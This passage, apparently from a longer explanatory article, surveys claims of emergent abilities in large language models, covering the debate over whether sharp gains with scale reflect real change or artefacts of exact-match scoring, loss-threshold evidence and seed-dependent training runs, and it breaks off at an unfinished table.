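# Three Claims of Emergence in Large Language Models and What Each One Assumes

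## What language models are trained to do, and what "emergence" has meant

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Since about 2021, researchers have used the word "emergence" for several things about them: abilities that jump sharply as models grow, abilities that nobody set out to train, and internal models of the world that form while a network learns to predict text. Evidence that would settle one of these claims is often irrelevant to another. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has pointed out that if abilities can appear without warning as models grow, dangerous ones can too.

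### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English tokens are roughly whole words, but Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in a 12-word German sentence. In their running example, a model receives the words "So long and thanks for" and gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To generate text, a program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the input and runs the model again.

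The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta, has 405 billion of them. The parameters start at random values. During pre-training, the first and longest stage, a program feeds the network text, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the parameters to make that token a little more probable. These adjustments reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over tokens. In the example, the loss on the next token is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the word is "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it is "that".

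This objective has no separate term for arithmetic, translation or law. But to lower its loss on the last word of "The square root of 4 is 2", another of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a model must give "2" a higher probability. Next-token prediction can therefore reward almost any skill whose results appear in text, which makes it hard to say what a model was or was not trained to do.

Scale means the size of a training run, measured by parameters, training data or training compute. Compute is usually counted in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Loss falls so regularly with scale that researchers can fit a formula, called a scaling law, to small training runs and use it to predict large ones. One well-known result is that, for a compute budget *C*, the best numbers of parameters and training tokens both grow roughly as the square root of *C*, so with four times the compute,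 both should about double. Developers rely on these fits. In *K2-Horizon*, a report on six open models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, the K2 Team (2026) chose its mix of training data by the benchmark scores it predicted at full scale.

### Prompting and further training

A trained model can attempt a task without any change to its parameters. In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved examples in the input, such as "12 + 45 = 57" and "30 + 18 = 48", and then an unsolved one, "26 + 51 =", which the model completes. Much of the early evidence about emergence comes from tests of this kind.

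Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by continuing training on a narrower set of data, such as requests to translate a sentence, each paired with a good translation. Reinforcement learning now usually follows pre-training. The model attempts a problem, a person or a program scores the whole answer, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a word problem that asks how many slices someone eats if they finish two 16-slice pizzas and two 8-slice pizzas. A program can reward any solution that ends in 48, regardless of the words before it.

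The largest K2-Horizon model went through all of these stages. The team first trained it to predict the next token on 15.1 trillion tokens, and then on a more carefully curated set of about 1.9 trillion. Next, the team used reinforcement learning to train five specialised copies for tasks including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. It then merged the copies into one model and fine-tuned the result. Even the pre-training data contained material close to the eventual tests. The model family's corpus includes about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, some of which are worked mathematics solutions and instruction-following examples.

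GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model studied in many of the first reports of emergence, had only pre-training. An ability observed in a 2026 model could have come from any of several training stages, and testing the finished model does not show which.

### From "More Is Different" to language models

The idea of emergence is much older than computing. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2026) traces it to John Stuart Mill, who separated effects that add up, as forces do in mechanics, from effects that differ in kind from their causes, as in chemistry. George Henry Lewes later coined the term "emergent" for the second kind. British philosophers built these ideas into a layered picture of nature, which lost support as reductionism spread.

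Temperature is a simple example of emergence. A single particle has no temperature. For a gas of *N* particles, temperature is essentially the average kinetic energy, with a relative fluctuation of about 1/√*N*. That is roughly a tenth for 100 particles, but far too small to notice for the 10²³ or so in an everyday quantity of gas, so one number can replace a huge list of particle speeds.

Language-model researchers writing about emergence usually cite *More Is Different*, a short essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepted that everything obeys the same fundamental laws, but he denied that someone who knew those laws could start from them and work out the rest of the universe, a claim he called the constructionist hypothesis. He wrote that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other.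 His best example was superconductivity, which physicists took 30 years to explain after they had all the laws they needed.

*Polanyi and Emergence before "More is Different"* (2016), a post on a condensed-matter physics blog, observed that Anderson's essay does not use the word "emergence". The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had already used the word as a chapter title in 1966. His example was that one cannot derive a vocabulary from phonetics, or a grammar from a vocabulary.

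The physicist John Hopfield applied the word "emergent" to neural networks in a 1982 paper that described memory as a collective property of many simple units. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) traces the idea in this field to that paper. Two later publications established how the word is used for language models. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) used "emergence" for behaviour that is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) applied it to any ability that is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models".

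Wei and colleagues trace their definition of emergence to Anderson's essay, and both concern a failure of extrapolation. But Anderson was writing about extrapolating from the properties of a few particles to the behaviour of matter in bulk, while Wei and colleagues were extrapolating a curve of test scores. CSET distinguishes the two senses. In the older sense, every ability of a neural network is emergent, because its designers specify only the network's structure and training procedure. In the newer sense, only abilities that appear suddenly and unpredictably with scale are emergent.

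By 2024 the usage had spread further. Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, a critical review of common claims about language models, found at least four meanings of "emergent property" in the research literature:

- a property that a model shows although nobody explicitly trained it to;
- a property that a model learned from its pre-training data;
- a property that smaller models lack and larger models have;
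- a property of that size-dependent kind which also appears sharply, and at a scale that nobody could foresee.

The first two meanings are close to opposites. "Not explicitly trained" can mean either that the data held nothing relevant or only that the developers did not know what the data held. Rogers and Luccioni also noticed that the size-dependent meaning can describe ordinary learning. If a small and a large model both train on text that resembles the test, the large one should score higher because it has more capacity to learn that text.

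### Three claims

By then, researchers were also calling models of the world inside the network emergent, a use that none of those four meanings covers. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, include these structures and divide the field's claims into three. They hold that emergence requires a simpler description inside the language model, which is a stricter standard than most of the literature they survey uses, but their division is useful whether or not one accepts that standard.

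The sharp-gain claim is that performance on some tasks stays near chance as models grow, then rises steeply past some scale. Three-digit addition is the standard example. Krakauer and colleagues report that a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. Most of the gain comes after 13 billion parameters, but Wei and colleagues put the threshold for three-digit arithmetic at 13 billion because they define it as the point where scores rise clearly above chance, which is close to zero for such sums.

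The untrained-ability claim is that models have abilities they were not specifically trained for. The leading example is few-shot prompting. Bommasani and colleagues describe how GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters compared with GPT-2's 1.5 billion, could adapt to a new task from its prompt alone, a property "neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". Other researchers have made the same kind of claim about analogies, numerical understanding and legal reasoning.

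The world-model claim is that training on next-token prediction alone produces an internal model of whatever generates the text. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with Othello, a game in which players place discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip the discs they trap. They trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves from 20 million randomly generated games, without giving it the rules or the board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Li and colleagues then trained a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen fact from a network's internal activations, and recovered the contents of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they altered the activations so that the probe's output matched a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit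 that board.

Any one of these claims can be true without the others. Li and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so their result is not evidence for or against sharp gains. An ability could also improve sharply with scale even if the training data contains many examples of it, or improve gradually even if the data contains none.

### What the claims assume

Krakauer and colleagues identify five assumptions behind the sharp-gain and untrained-ability claims: the ability is new, it is general, it does not rely on memorised data or other shortcuts, simpler models lack it, and it is unexpected or unpredictable given the training data and the size of the model. They judged that nobody had conclusively verified any of these assumptions.

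Ruling out memorisation does not show that an ability is new. If a model's training data contains thousands of worked additions but none of the sums on the test, the model cannot have memorised the answers, yet the ability is hardly new, because the data demonstrated it. Contamination is the narrower problem of test items, or close equivalents, appearing in the training data. A shortcut is a pattern that gives right answers without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, if the correct options in a multiple-choice test tend to be the longest, a model can score well by preferring long options. Even without shortcuts, success on one test does not show that an ability is general. A model that adds correctly in the usual notation may fail when the numbers are written as words.

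The remaining two assumptions, that smaller models lack the ability and that its appearance was unpredictable, depend on how thoroughly researchers have checked. A small model may fail at a task because its prompt was poor or its training data was inadequate, and Wei and colleagues acknowledged that better data might produce an ability at a smaller scale. A result that surprised its discoverers may also have been predictable from smaller runs, if someone had tried to predict it. The sharp-gain claim relies most on these two assumptions, which are part of how Wei and colleagues characterise an emergent ability, while the untrained-ability claim relies most on novelty.

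In a separate discussion of the world-model claim, Krakauer and colleagues doubt that Othello-GPT's internal model is as compressed as the first papers implied, and they find only weak evidence that it is responsible for the network's legal moves. They also note that recovering an accurate world model from a next-token predictor is very difficult. These doubts correspond to three conditions the claim has to meet. The internal structure must be accurate, matching the true state of the world across many situations. It must be compact, meaning simpler than a long list of rules for particular cases. And the network must use it, since a probe can find information in the activations that doesn't affect the output.

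| Claim | Assumption | Question for an experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp-gain and untrained-ability | The ability is new | Did the training data already demonstrate it? |
| Sharp-gain and untrained-ability | It is general | Does accuracy hold on altered and unfamiliar versions of the task? |
| Sharp-gain and untrained-ability | It does not rest on memorisation or shortcuts | Does accuracy hold on items absent from the training data, and after testers remove the patterns a shortcut would exploit? |
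| Sharp-gain and untrained-ability | Simpler models lack it | Do smaller models still fail with better data, prompts or fine-tuning? |
| Sharp-gain and untrained-ability | It is unpredictable | Can forecasters predict the large model's score from smaller runs alone? |
| World-model | The internal structure is accurate | Does it match the true state, including in rare situations? |
| World-model | It is compact | Is it simpler than a collection of separate rules for special cases? |
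| World-model | The network uses it | Does changing it alter the output as the hypothesis predicts? |

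## Sharp gains with scale, and the objection that the scoring creates them

The graphs in the 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues show test scores rising steeply with training compute, but the paper's definition of an emergent ability does not mention steepness. Wei and colleagues compare the rise from near-chance scores to a phase transition in physics, such as water freezing.

### The evidence from 2022

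Several of Wei and colleagues' examples come from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Its arithmetic test covers three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. The researchers compared results for GPT-3 and for LaMDA, a family of Google models, with two solved examples in each prompt. Both families scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute. Scores then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs for GPT-3, in the 13-billion-parameter version, and at about 10²³ FLOPs for LaMDA, in the 68-billion-parameter version. The threshold for arithmetic therefore differs between model families.

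MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law. Each question has four options, so guessing earns about 25%. Wei and colleagues looked at GPT-3 and two DeepMind model families, Gopher and Chinchilla. Models with up to roughly 10 billion parameters, trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less, did no better than guessing on average. Models with 70 to 280 billion parameters, trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ FLOPs, did much better.

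In the Word in Context test, a model must decide whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla could not beat guessing even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause, since it predicts each token only from the text before it, and they suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. But PaLM, a later Google model, kept the one-directional design and beat guessing at 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, about eight times the compute of GPT-3. This is the paper's best case for unpredictability because experts had drawn the wrong conclusion from a flat curve.

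The graphs are less informative about how steep the gains are, because there were few models to plot. Gopher's two largest versions have 7 and 280 billion parameters, and the larger took about 43 times as much compute to train. For Chinchilla, the corresponding ratio of compute is about 66. A line between two points so far apart can look like a jump even if performance improves gradually between them.

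Sharp gains also appeared in only a minority of tasks. Two of the paper's authors sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and labelled 67 of them emergent. On the others, scores rose smoothly, stayed flat at every size or followed no clear pattern. Arithmetic and mathematics had a relatively low share of emergent tasks, which surprised Wei and colleagues because some of the earliest examples had come from arithmetic. *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022), by Wei, the paper's first author, combined the 67 tasks with 51 MMLU subjects and 19 other cases. That list became the main target of the objection that followed.

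### How exact scoring can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, accept that large models solve problems that small ones usually get wrong. They argue that a model's skill may improve gradually while the score researchers calculate from its answers jumps.

Their argument starts from the loss. Suppose that a model with *N* parameters has a loss per token that falls as a power law:

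loss = (*c*/*N*)ᵃ

where *c* and *a* are positive constants. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the right token, so that probability is

*p* = exp(−loss)

which rises smoothly towards 1 as *N* grows. An exact-match score awards a point only if every token of the answer is right. If the answer has *L* tokens, and the model gets each one right or wrong independently of the others, its chance of a point is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. The expected number of wrong tokens is *L*(1 − *p*), which falls in a straight line as *p* rises. For an answer of five tokens:

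| Chance *p* of getting one token right | Exact match, *p*⁵ | Expected wrong tokens, 5(1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 0.05 |

Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 14 percentage points to the exact-match score, and raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 42. Both steps reduce the average number of wrong tokens per answer by one.

Graphs of scaling usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, so each equal step multiplies the number of parameters by a fixed factor and, under the power law, divides the loss by another fixed factor. Suppose every tenfold increase in parameters halves the loss, and the smallest model gets one token in 16 right. Over five tenfold steps, exact match on five tokens goes from 0.0001% to 0.1%, 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%, while the expected number of wrong tokens goes from 4.7 to 3.8, 2.5, 1.5, 0.8 and 0.4. The exact-match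 curve looks flat at first and then climbs, although the model has not changed suddenly.

Longer answers shift this curve towards larger models without making it steeper on a logarithmic axis. A set of models that covers the middle of the curve for one-token answers may therefore cover only the flat part and the start of the rise for five-token answers. Small tests make the flat part look even flatter. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% will score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

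The usual score on multiple-choice tests has a threshold, because the model gets a point only if it assigns the correct option a higher probability than any other. With two options, raising that probability from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the score from zero to one. Schaeffer and colleagues propose the Brier score as a continuous alternative. For two options, they square the difference between 1 and the probability of the correct option, so the same change improves the score only from 0.26 to 0.24, where lower is better.

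The calculation for longer answers assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not. When a model adds numbers, for instance, one failure to carry can make several digits wrong. The more a model's errors cluster in the same answers, the weaker the effect becomes. If all five tokens were always right or wrong together, exact match would equal *p*.

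### Three tests of the objection

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested the GPT-3 family, including its instruction-trained variants, because outsiders could query those models. OpenAI then offered models of 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers asked the models to multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt, and scored the same outputs in two ways. As model size increased, exact-match accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply. Performance improved steadily with size when the researchers instead measured token edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer.

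They then generated more test questions to measure very low success rates. Every model now scored above chance, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as *p*ᴸ predicts. This result challenges the definition of emergence as well as the shape of the curve, because if even the smallest model sometimes gets such a sum right, it has the ability in a weak and unreliable form. But the experiment tested only four model sizes, and the largest model has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so the experiment could not trace the curve through the range where most of the gain occurs.

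Later experiments looked more closely at small models. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) used repeated sampling to detect success rates far too low for an ordinary test. Small models succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate rose steadily with size. The power law also predicts a particular curve. It implies that

−ln(exact match) = *L*(*c*/*N*)ᵃ

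so the logarithm of the left-hand side should fall in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *N*. The experiments found an almost straight line of this kind. On several tasks, however, the curve bent, because performance improved faster and faster compared with the formula. The researchers called this accelerated emergence. Those curves were still smooth, so the smaller models were improving before anyone would have noticed, but one power law could not describe them.

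The three-digit addition scores of 1%, 8% and 80%, at 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters, fit the formula fairly well. A power-law curve through the first two points reaches about 72% at 175 billion, or anywhere from about 60% to 83% once rounding in the published scores is allowed for. The fit shows that a rise from 8% to 80% needs no break in the underlying trend, although a fit made after the event does not show that anyone could have forecast the result. Each doubling in parameters would have to cut the loss on these sums by about 40%, whereas the loss on ordinary text falls by only a few per cent. Even if the scoring explains the jump, the reason addition improves so quickly would still need explaining.

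For their second test, Schaeffer and colleagues surveyed BIG-Bench. They reasoned that sharp gains would appear under any reasonable metric if they came from the models, but would cluster under a few metrics if they came from the scoring. Using a numerical measure of how abruptly a score changes, they found possible sharp gains under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. In Wei's hand-made list, the gains appeared under only four metrics, and two of them, exact match and the multiple-choice score, accounted for more than 92% of the cases. The more common those two metrics are in BIG-Bench as a whole, the less the 92% supports the scoring explanation, since popular metrics would account for most of the sharp gains even if scoring had nothing to do with them.

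A more direct comparison avoids that problem. LaMDA's outputs were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which its multiple-choice accuracy rose sharply and rescored the outputs with the Brier score, and the sharp gains disappeared. They also warned that some apparent sudden gains may be due to chance, because BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, which allows tens of thousands of combinations.

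For the third test, they tried to create jumps in networks that process images, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a score that counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, and for some cutoffs the score jumped. In two other experiments, networks that classified handwritten characters improved gradually on single images, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they had to classify several in a row without a mistake.

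The image experiments show that scoring alone can create a sharp gain, but showing that it created a particular gain in a language model would require rescoring that model's outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues write that some previously reported abilities appear to be mirages, and they explicitly do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not test Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM, which supplied much of the original evidence, because those models were private.

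### Disputes over the rescoring

Berti and colleagues object to several of these analyses, including the use of edit distance to measure arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. A smooth curve in edit distance may therefore show that models' answers look more like the right one, not that the models are getting better at adding. This objection weakens the inference from steadily improving digits to a steadily improving ability to add, but it doesn't affect the derivation, which needs only the chance of getting each token right.

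Berti and colleagues' second complaint is that the graph of results from the larger test sets has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to 100% takes up no more space than a rise from 0.1% to 1%. They point out that accuracy on longer answers still went from under 10% to nearly 100% as models approached 100 billion parameters, and they ask why that should not count as a significant jump. They are right that the models' accuracy still rose steeply, but this does not restore the claim that smaller models lacked the ability, because the same graph shows them getting some sums right.

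They also criticise the emergence score, the numerical measure in the BIG-Bench survey. The score is the difference between the best and worst results in a model family, divided by the square root of the median squared change from one model size to the next. It is positive if the best result comes from a larger model than the worst. Berti and colleagues report that the survey counted a case as emergent only if its score exceeded 100, and they suggest that scores between 20 and 100 might also qualify.

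Their example is a family of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The changes between sizes are 5, 10 and 70 points, with a median of 10. The emergence score is the total gain of 85 points divided by that median, or 8.5. Most people would call the last step a jump, but 8.5 is below both the range that Berti and colleagues propose and the cutoff they criticise. The problem may be that the score is poor at detecting jumps when a family has only a few sizes. If so, the count of 5 metrics out of 39 may miss genuine jumps. The 92% figure does not have this weakness, since it comes from Wei's hand-made list.

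### Classification tasks and intermediate steps

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection in 2022. They warned that exact match could hide gradual progress, and they measured the loss of LaMDA models on six emergent BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, the loss was already falling at model sizes where the usual score was close to chance. Yet they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, partly because sharp gains also appear on classification tasks such as MMLU and Word in Context. In these tasks a model picks one option, so it cannot lose credit for a single slip in a long answer.

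This reply rules out the *p*ᴸ calculation for such tasks, but a threshold could still create the jump. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which each answer has a hidden continuous score, *Z*, whose average rises steadily with the logarithm of scale. The benchmark reports only the proportion of answers with *Z* above some threshold, and that proportion can change sharply even though the average does not.

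The proportion of questions above the threshold changes more sharply when the questions are similar. Suppose the average of *Z* starts half a unit below the threshold and rises by one unit when scale increases tenfold. If the questions are very similar and *Z* has a standard deviation of 0.25, the proportion above the threshold goes from 2% to 98%. If they vary widely and the standard deviation is 2, it goes only from 40% to 60%. MMLU mixes easy and hard questions from 57 subjects, so a threshold on each question should not by itself make the overall average jump. For broad tests like this, the reply from classification tasks supports much of the sharp-gain claim, but it is weaker for narrow tests with similar questions.

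The 2022 paper also considers problems with several steps. If one wrong step ruins the final answer, the final score will lag behind the quality of the steps. Wei and colleagues argue that this does not explain why the quality of the steps suddenly rises above random. Their argument works only if the rise is sudden, but in the calculation by Schaeffer and colleagues, each step improves gradually.

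Wei and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that scale changes more than the final score. In one, they rescored three tasks that require written answers with metrics that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. The gains remained sharp. Schaeffer and colleagues respond that these metrics are far from smooth too. BLEU multiplies the results for single words, pairs, triples and groups of four, so a zero for any of these makes the whole score zero. A three-word answer that matches its reference perfectly can score zero because it contains no group of four words. In simulations, small increases in the error rate per token also made ROUGE fall sharply. This part of the evidence is therefore weaker than it first appeared, because partial credit does not guarantee a smooth score.

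The loss measurements are harder to attribute to scoring. Wei and colleagues measured loss on three written-answer tasks, and on all three the curve bent at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply. The clearest example is a task in which models convert text from the International Phonetic Alphabet. *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (Wei, 2023) describes a large kink in the loss on this task that breaks the earlier trend. Loss has no pass mark and does not require a whole answer to be right, so neither mechanism proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues can produce the kink. The measurements therefore support part of the sharp-gain claim, that the rate of improvement changed. They also show that small models were already improving, which counts against a complete absence of the ability.

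### A tipping point in pre-training loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, had an advantage over earlier researchers because they trained their own models. All the models shared the same mixture of English and Chinese text, the same tokens and almost the same design. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and were each trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens. The researchers saved a copy of each main model about every 43 billion tokens, which gave them many more points on the curve than the 2022 graphs had. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch.

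"Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective" plots models' scores on 12 sets of questions against pre-training loss instead of parameters or compute. Models with the same loss had about the same score, whatever their size. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and general knowledge, scores improved smoothly from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (Chinese exams), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to climb.

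Question format does not explain the difference. RACE, one of the eight tests with smooth gains, uses multiple-choice exam questions much like MMLU's, and both tests include solved examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues suspect that difficulty matters. RACE supplies a passage with the needed information, whereas MMLU requires knowledge from outside the prompt. Du and colleagues do not explain why four such different tests should share a threshold.

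To test whether thresholds in the scoring were responsible, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It too stayed flat until the same loss, then began to rise. The second was the Brier score, the measure under which LaMDA's sharp gains had disappeared. It improved before the tipping point, but Du and colleagues argue that this early improvement did not reflect any knowledge of the answers.

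On a multiple-choice question, the Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. If there are four options and each letter is correct equally often, a hypothetical model that ignores the questions and always puts 100% on option A would have an error of 0 on a quarter of them and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. A model that also ignores the questions but gives each option 25% would have an error of 0.75² + 3 × 0.25², or 0.75, on every question. Its score is half the first model's, even though neither model uses the questions. Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the level of guessing, and their models did not beat it until the loss fell to about 2.2. The probability of the correct option is a better measure in this respect, since it averages 25% for both hypothetical models.

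Du and colleagues applied the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues had rescored. They had to guess how the published Brier scores were calculated, but on their reading only the largest LaMDA model did better than chance. If they are right, the smooth curves mostly showed small models becoming less overconfident, and the ability to choose correct answers still appeared only at large scale.

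Other researchers found related problems with continuous scores. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) proposed a version of the Brier score that ignores how a model divides probability among the wrong options. This removes only some of the distortion. For the two imaginary models, the squared error would still fall from 0.75 to about 0.56. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, concluded that multiple-choice performance depends on the probabilities of the specific wrong options as well as the right one. Wei and colleagues had seen this in LaMDA. On three classification tasks, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as models grew, then separated at about the size where accuracy rose. A smooth increase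 in the probability of the right answer therefore does not by itself show that a model can tell it from the wrong ones.

Du and colleagues propose a new definition: an ability is emergent if models with higher pre-training loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. They connect this to the older definition with a standard scaling law. With a fixed amount of training data,

loss = *E* + (*N*₀/*N*)ᵃ

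where *E* is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and *N*₀ and *a* are positive constants. If an ability appears when loss falls below a threshold *η*, it appears in models with more than

*N*₀ / (*η* − *E*)^(1/*a*)

parameters. A smooth fall in loss can in this way produce a threshold in size. If *E* is above *η*, no model trained on that data will gain the ability, however large it is.

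This is strong evidence that, at least on multiple-choice exams, some models really do perform at chance until they reach a particular point in training. But it supports only part of the sharp-gain claim. After that point, scores climbed gradually rather than jumping. For GSM8K, the researchers reported only exact match, so the original objection remains open for mathematics. The threshold is also a level of loss rather than a model size, so a small model can cross it if trained for long enough. Other developers cannot assume that the threshold in their own models will be a loss of 2.2, because the value depends on the training text and how it is divided into tokens.

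### Whether partial success matters

In a 2023 reply, Wei accepted that some tasks improve smoothly under another metric, but argued that the sharp gains still matter. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is close but still wrong, and any rule for giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. Wei thought smoother metrics would matter if they helped researchers predict the exact score, but had seen no substantial evidence that they did.

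The 2023 post *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the computer science blog Windows on Theory, compares the dispute to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many practical tasks depend on clearing the hurdle, especially those that require a long chain of reasoning in which one mistake can lead to a wrong answer. If a task has 100 steps and each must be right, a success rate of 95% per step gives less than a 1% chance of finishing. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. A model can therefore go from almost always failing a task to usually completing it while its success rate per step rises by less than five percentage points.

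This argument uses the same mathematics as the objection, so it cannot show that anything sudden happened inside the model. It does show why sharp gains matter in practice, since a user, or an official worried about a dangerous ability, cares about when a model can finish the whole job. It also supports a limited form of unpredictability. As Windows on Theory points out, researchers often do not know how to break a complex task into simpler parts before a model has solved it, so they may not know which gradual improvement to measure. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar criticism in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), saying that the work by Schaeffer and colleagues does not explain which metrics will improve suddenly, or when.

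Wei offers chain-of-thought prompting as another sign of qualitative change. The prompt includes worked solutions so that the model writes out its own intermediate steps. In the 2022 paper, this beat direct answering on mathematical word problems only at around 10²³ FLOPs and above, and Wei notes that it makes small models worse. This reversal doesn't require a sudden change either. If models of every size answer a problem directly with 20% accuracy, and a written solution takes five correct steps, then writing out the steps hurts when accuracy per step is below about 72% and helps above that.

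Wei observes that on some tasks, performance gets worse over several increases in size and then suddenly improves. This pattern is harder to explain as an effect of the scoring. If *p* rises steadily, so does *p*ᴸ, so exact match cannot turn steady improvement into a decline. Something other than strict scoring must account for those curves.

Wei also answers two complaints about the graphs. Critics had suggested that a logarithmic horizontal axis creates the appearance of a jump. Wei redrew the arithmetic results on a linear axis, and GPT-3's rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still visible. Others argued that any curve would look continuous with enough model sizes. Wei concedes that this may be true in theory, but answers that the rise still couldn't be predicted from the flat part of the curve. That reply applies only to predictions from accuracy scores. More sensitive measurements,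 such as those that detected one success in 100,000 attempts, might still predict the rise.

### Evidence from continuous measures and larger samples

More recent studies have looked for sudden changes without relying on exact match. The survey by Berti and colleagues includes one by Gu and colleagues, who trained models on a mixture of web pages and invented biographies. The models' knowledge of the biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the proportion of biographies, and the change was visible in the loss. The survey also covers experiments in which training runs that differ only in their random seed split into low-scoring and high-scoring groups, even under a continuous measure.

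Sun and Wang found no sharp transitions in a much larger comparison. As Berti and colleagues report, it covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and the curves were continuous on all twelve, though some went down as well as up. This casts doubt on whether sharp gains are typical of language models. But the comparison mixed models with different designs and training data. If each family improved suddenly at a different size, as GPT-3 and LaMDA did in arithmetic, the average across families would still look gradual.

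*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases but not all. Researchers have observed sharp transitions in continuous metrics, in the loss on individual examples and in the internal activations of models during a single training run. The review treats as an open question which sudden changes in behaviour reflect a real change in how the model works.

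## What changes inside a model when an ability appears suddenly

Two models with the same design and training data can produce different scaling curves, one smooth and one sudden, sometimes only because their random seeds differ. A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training text. Most scaling graphs show one run per model size, so readers cannot separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed.

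Researchers studying what changes during a jump have mostly looked at attention heads. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers, and each layer contains several heads. For every token, a head assigns weights to that token and the ones before it. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much information the head takes from each token. The full set of weights for a piece of text is the head's attention pattern. An untrained head spreads its weight almost evenly, but training can make it concentrate on particular tokens, such as the previous one.

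### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums. At each size they trained 200 models that differed only in their random seed. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs and their accuracy both rose gradually. But the most common score jumped, because at some size success became more common than failure.

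A made-up example shows how this affects a graph with one run per size. Suppose that a failing run always scores 5%:

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
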